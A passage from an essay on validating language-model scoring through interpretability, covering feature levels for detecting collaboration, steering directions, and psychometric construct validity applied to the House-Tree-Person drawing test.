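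In the question about Kendra and Alex, a rater with the first level would have a feature for collaboration that responds to "ask the group" and "share out the work" as well as to the word itself. A rater with the second level would also register that Kendra asks the group only after setting the deadlines. A rater with the third would apply a general principle about shared decisions to an unfamiliar conflict. These levels could help explain uneven results. A model that misses the change from "before" to "after" may have the concept of collaboration but fail to track what happened.

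Because the same model also has cruder mechanisms, finding a good feature for collaboration doesn't show that a particular score came from it.

### Whether the construct is real

Researchers who find a direction inside a model that controls a score still have to show that they have labelled it correctly. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) applies the standards of psychological testing to this problem. For a direction labelled "insecurity", researchers would have to show that it responds to insecurity in both drawings and written accounts, does not respond to irrelevant features such as drawing skill, and relates to other qualities as psychologists expect. They would also have to show that the model's readings depend on it.

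Passing all these checks would show that the model has and uses a concept of insecurity, but not that its readings of drawings are correct. A model could have an equally clear direction for the temperament that astrology attributes to people born under Leo, whether or not they have it.

Under the psychologist Denny Borsboom's account of validity, summarised in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the scores. In the spacewalk task, the pupil's understanding affects what she writes, her words affect the model's activations, and the activations determine the score. Steering tests only the last of these links. The first link is reasonably secure in physics, since a pupil who understands how sound travels is more likely to explain it correctly.

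The first link in the HTP runs from a person's insecurity to the size of the house they draw. This link lies outside the model, so only an external criterion can test it. Even without such a criterion, internal evidence could count against an HTP model. If the model's readings of insecurity rose and fell with an internal direction representing poor drawing skill, we would have reason enough to distrust them.
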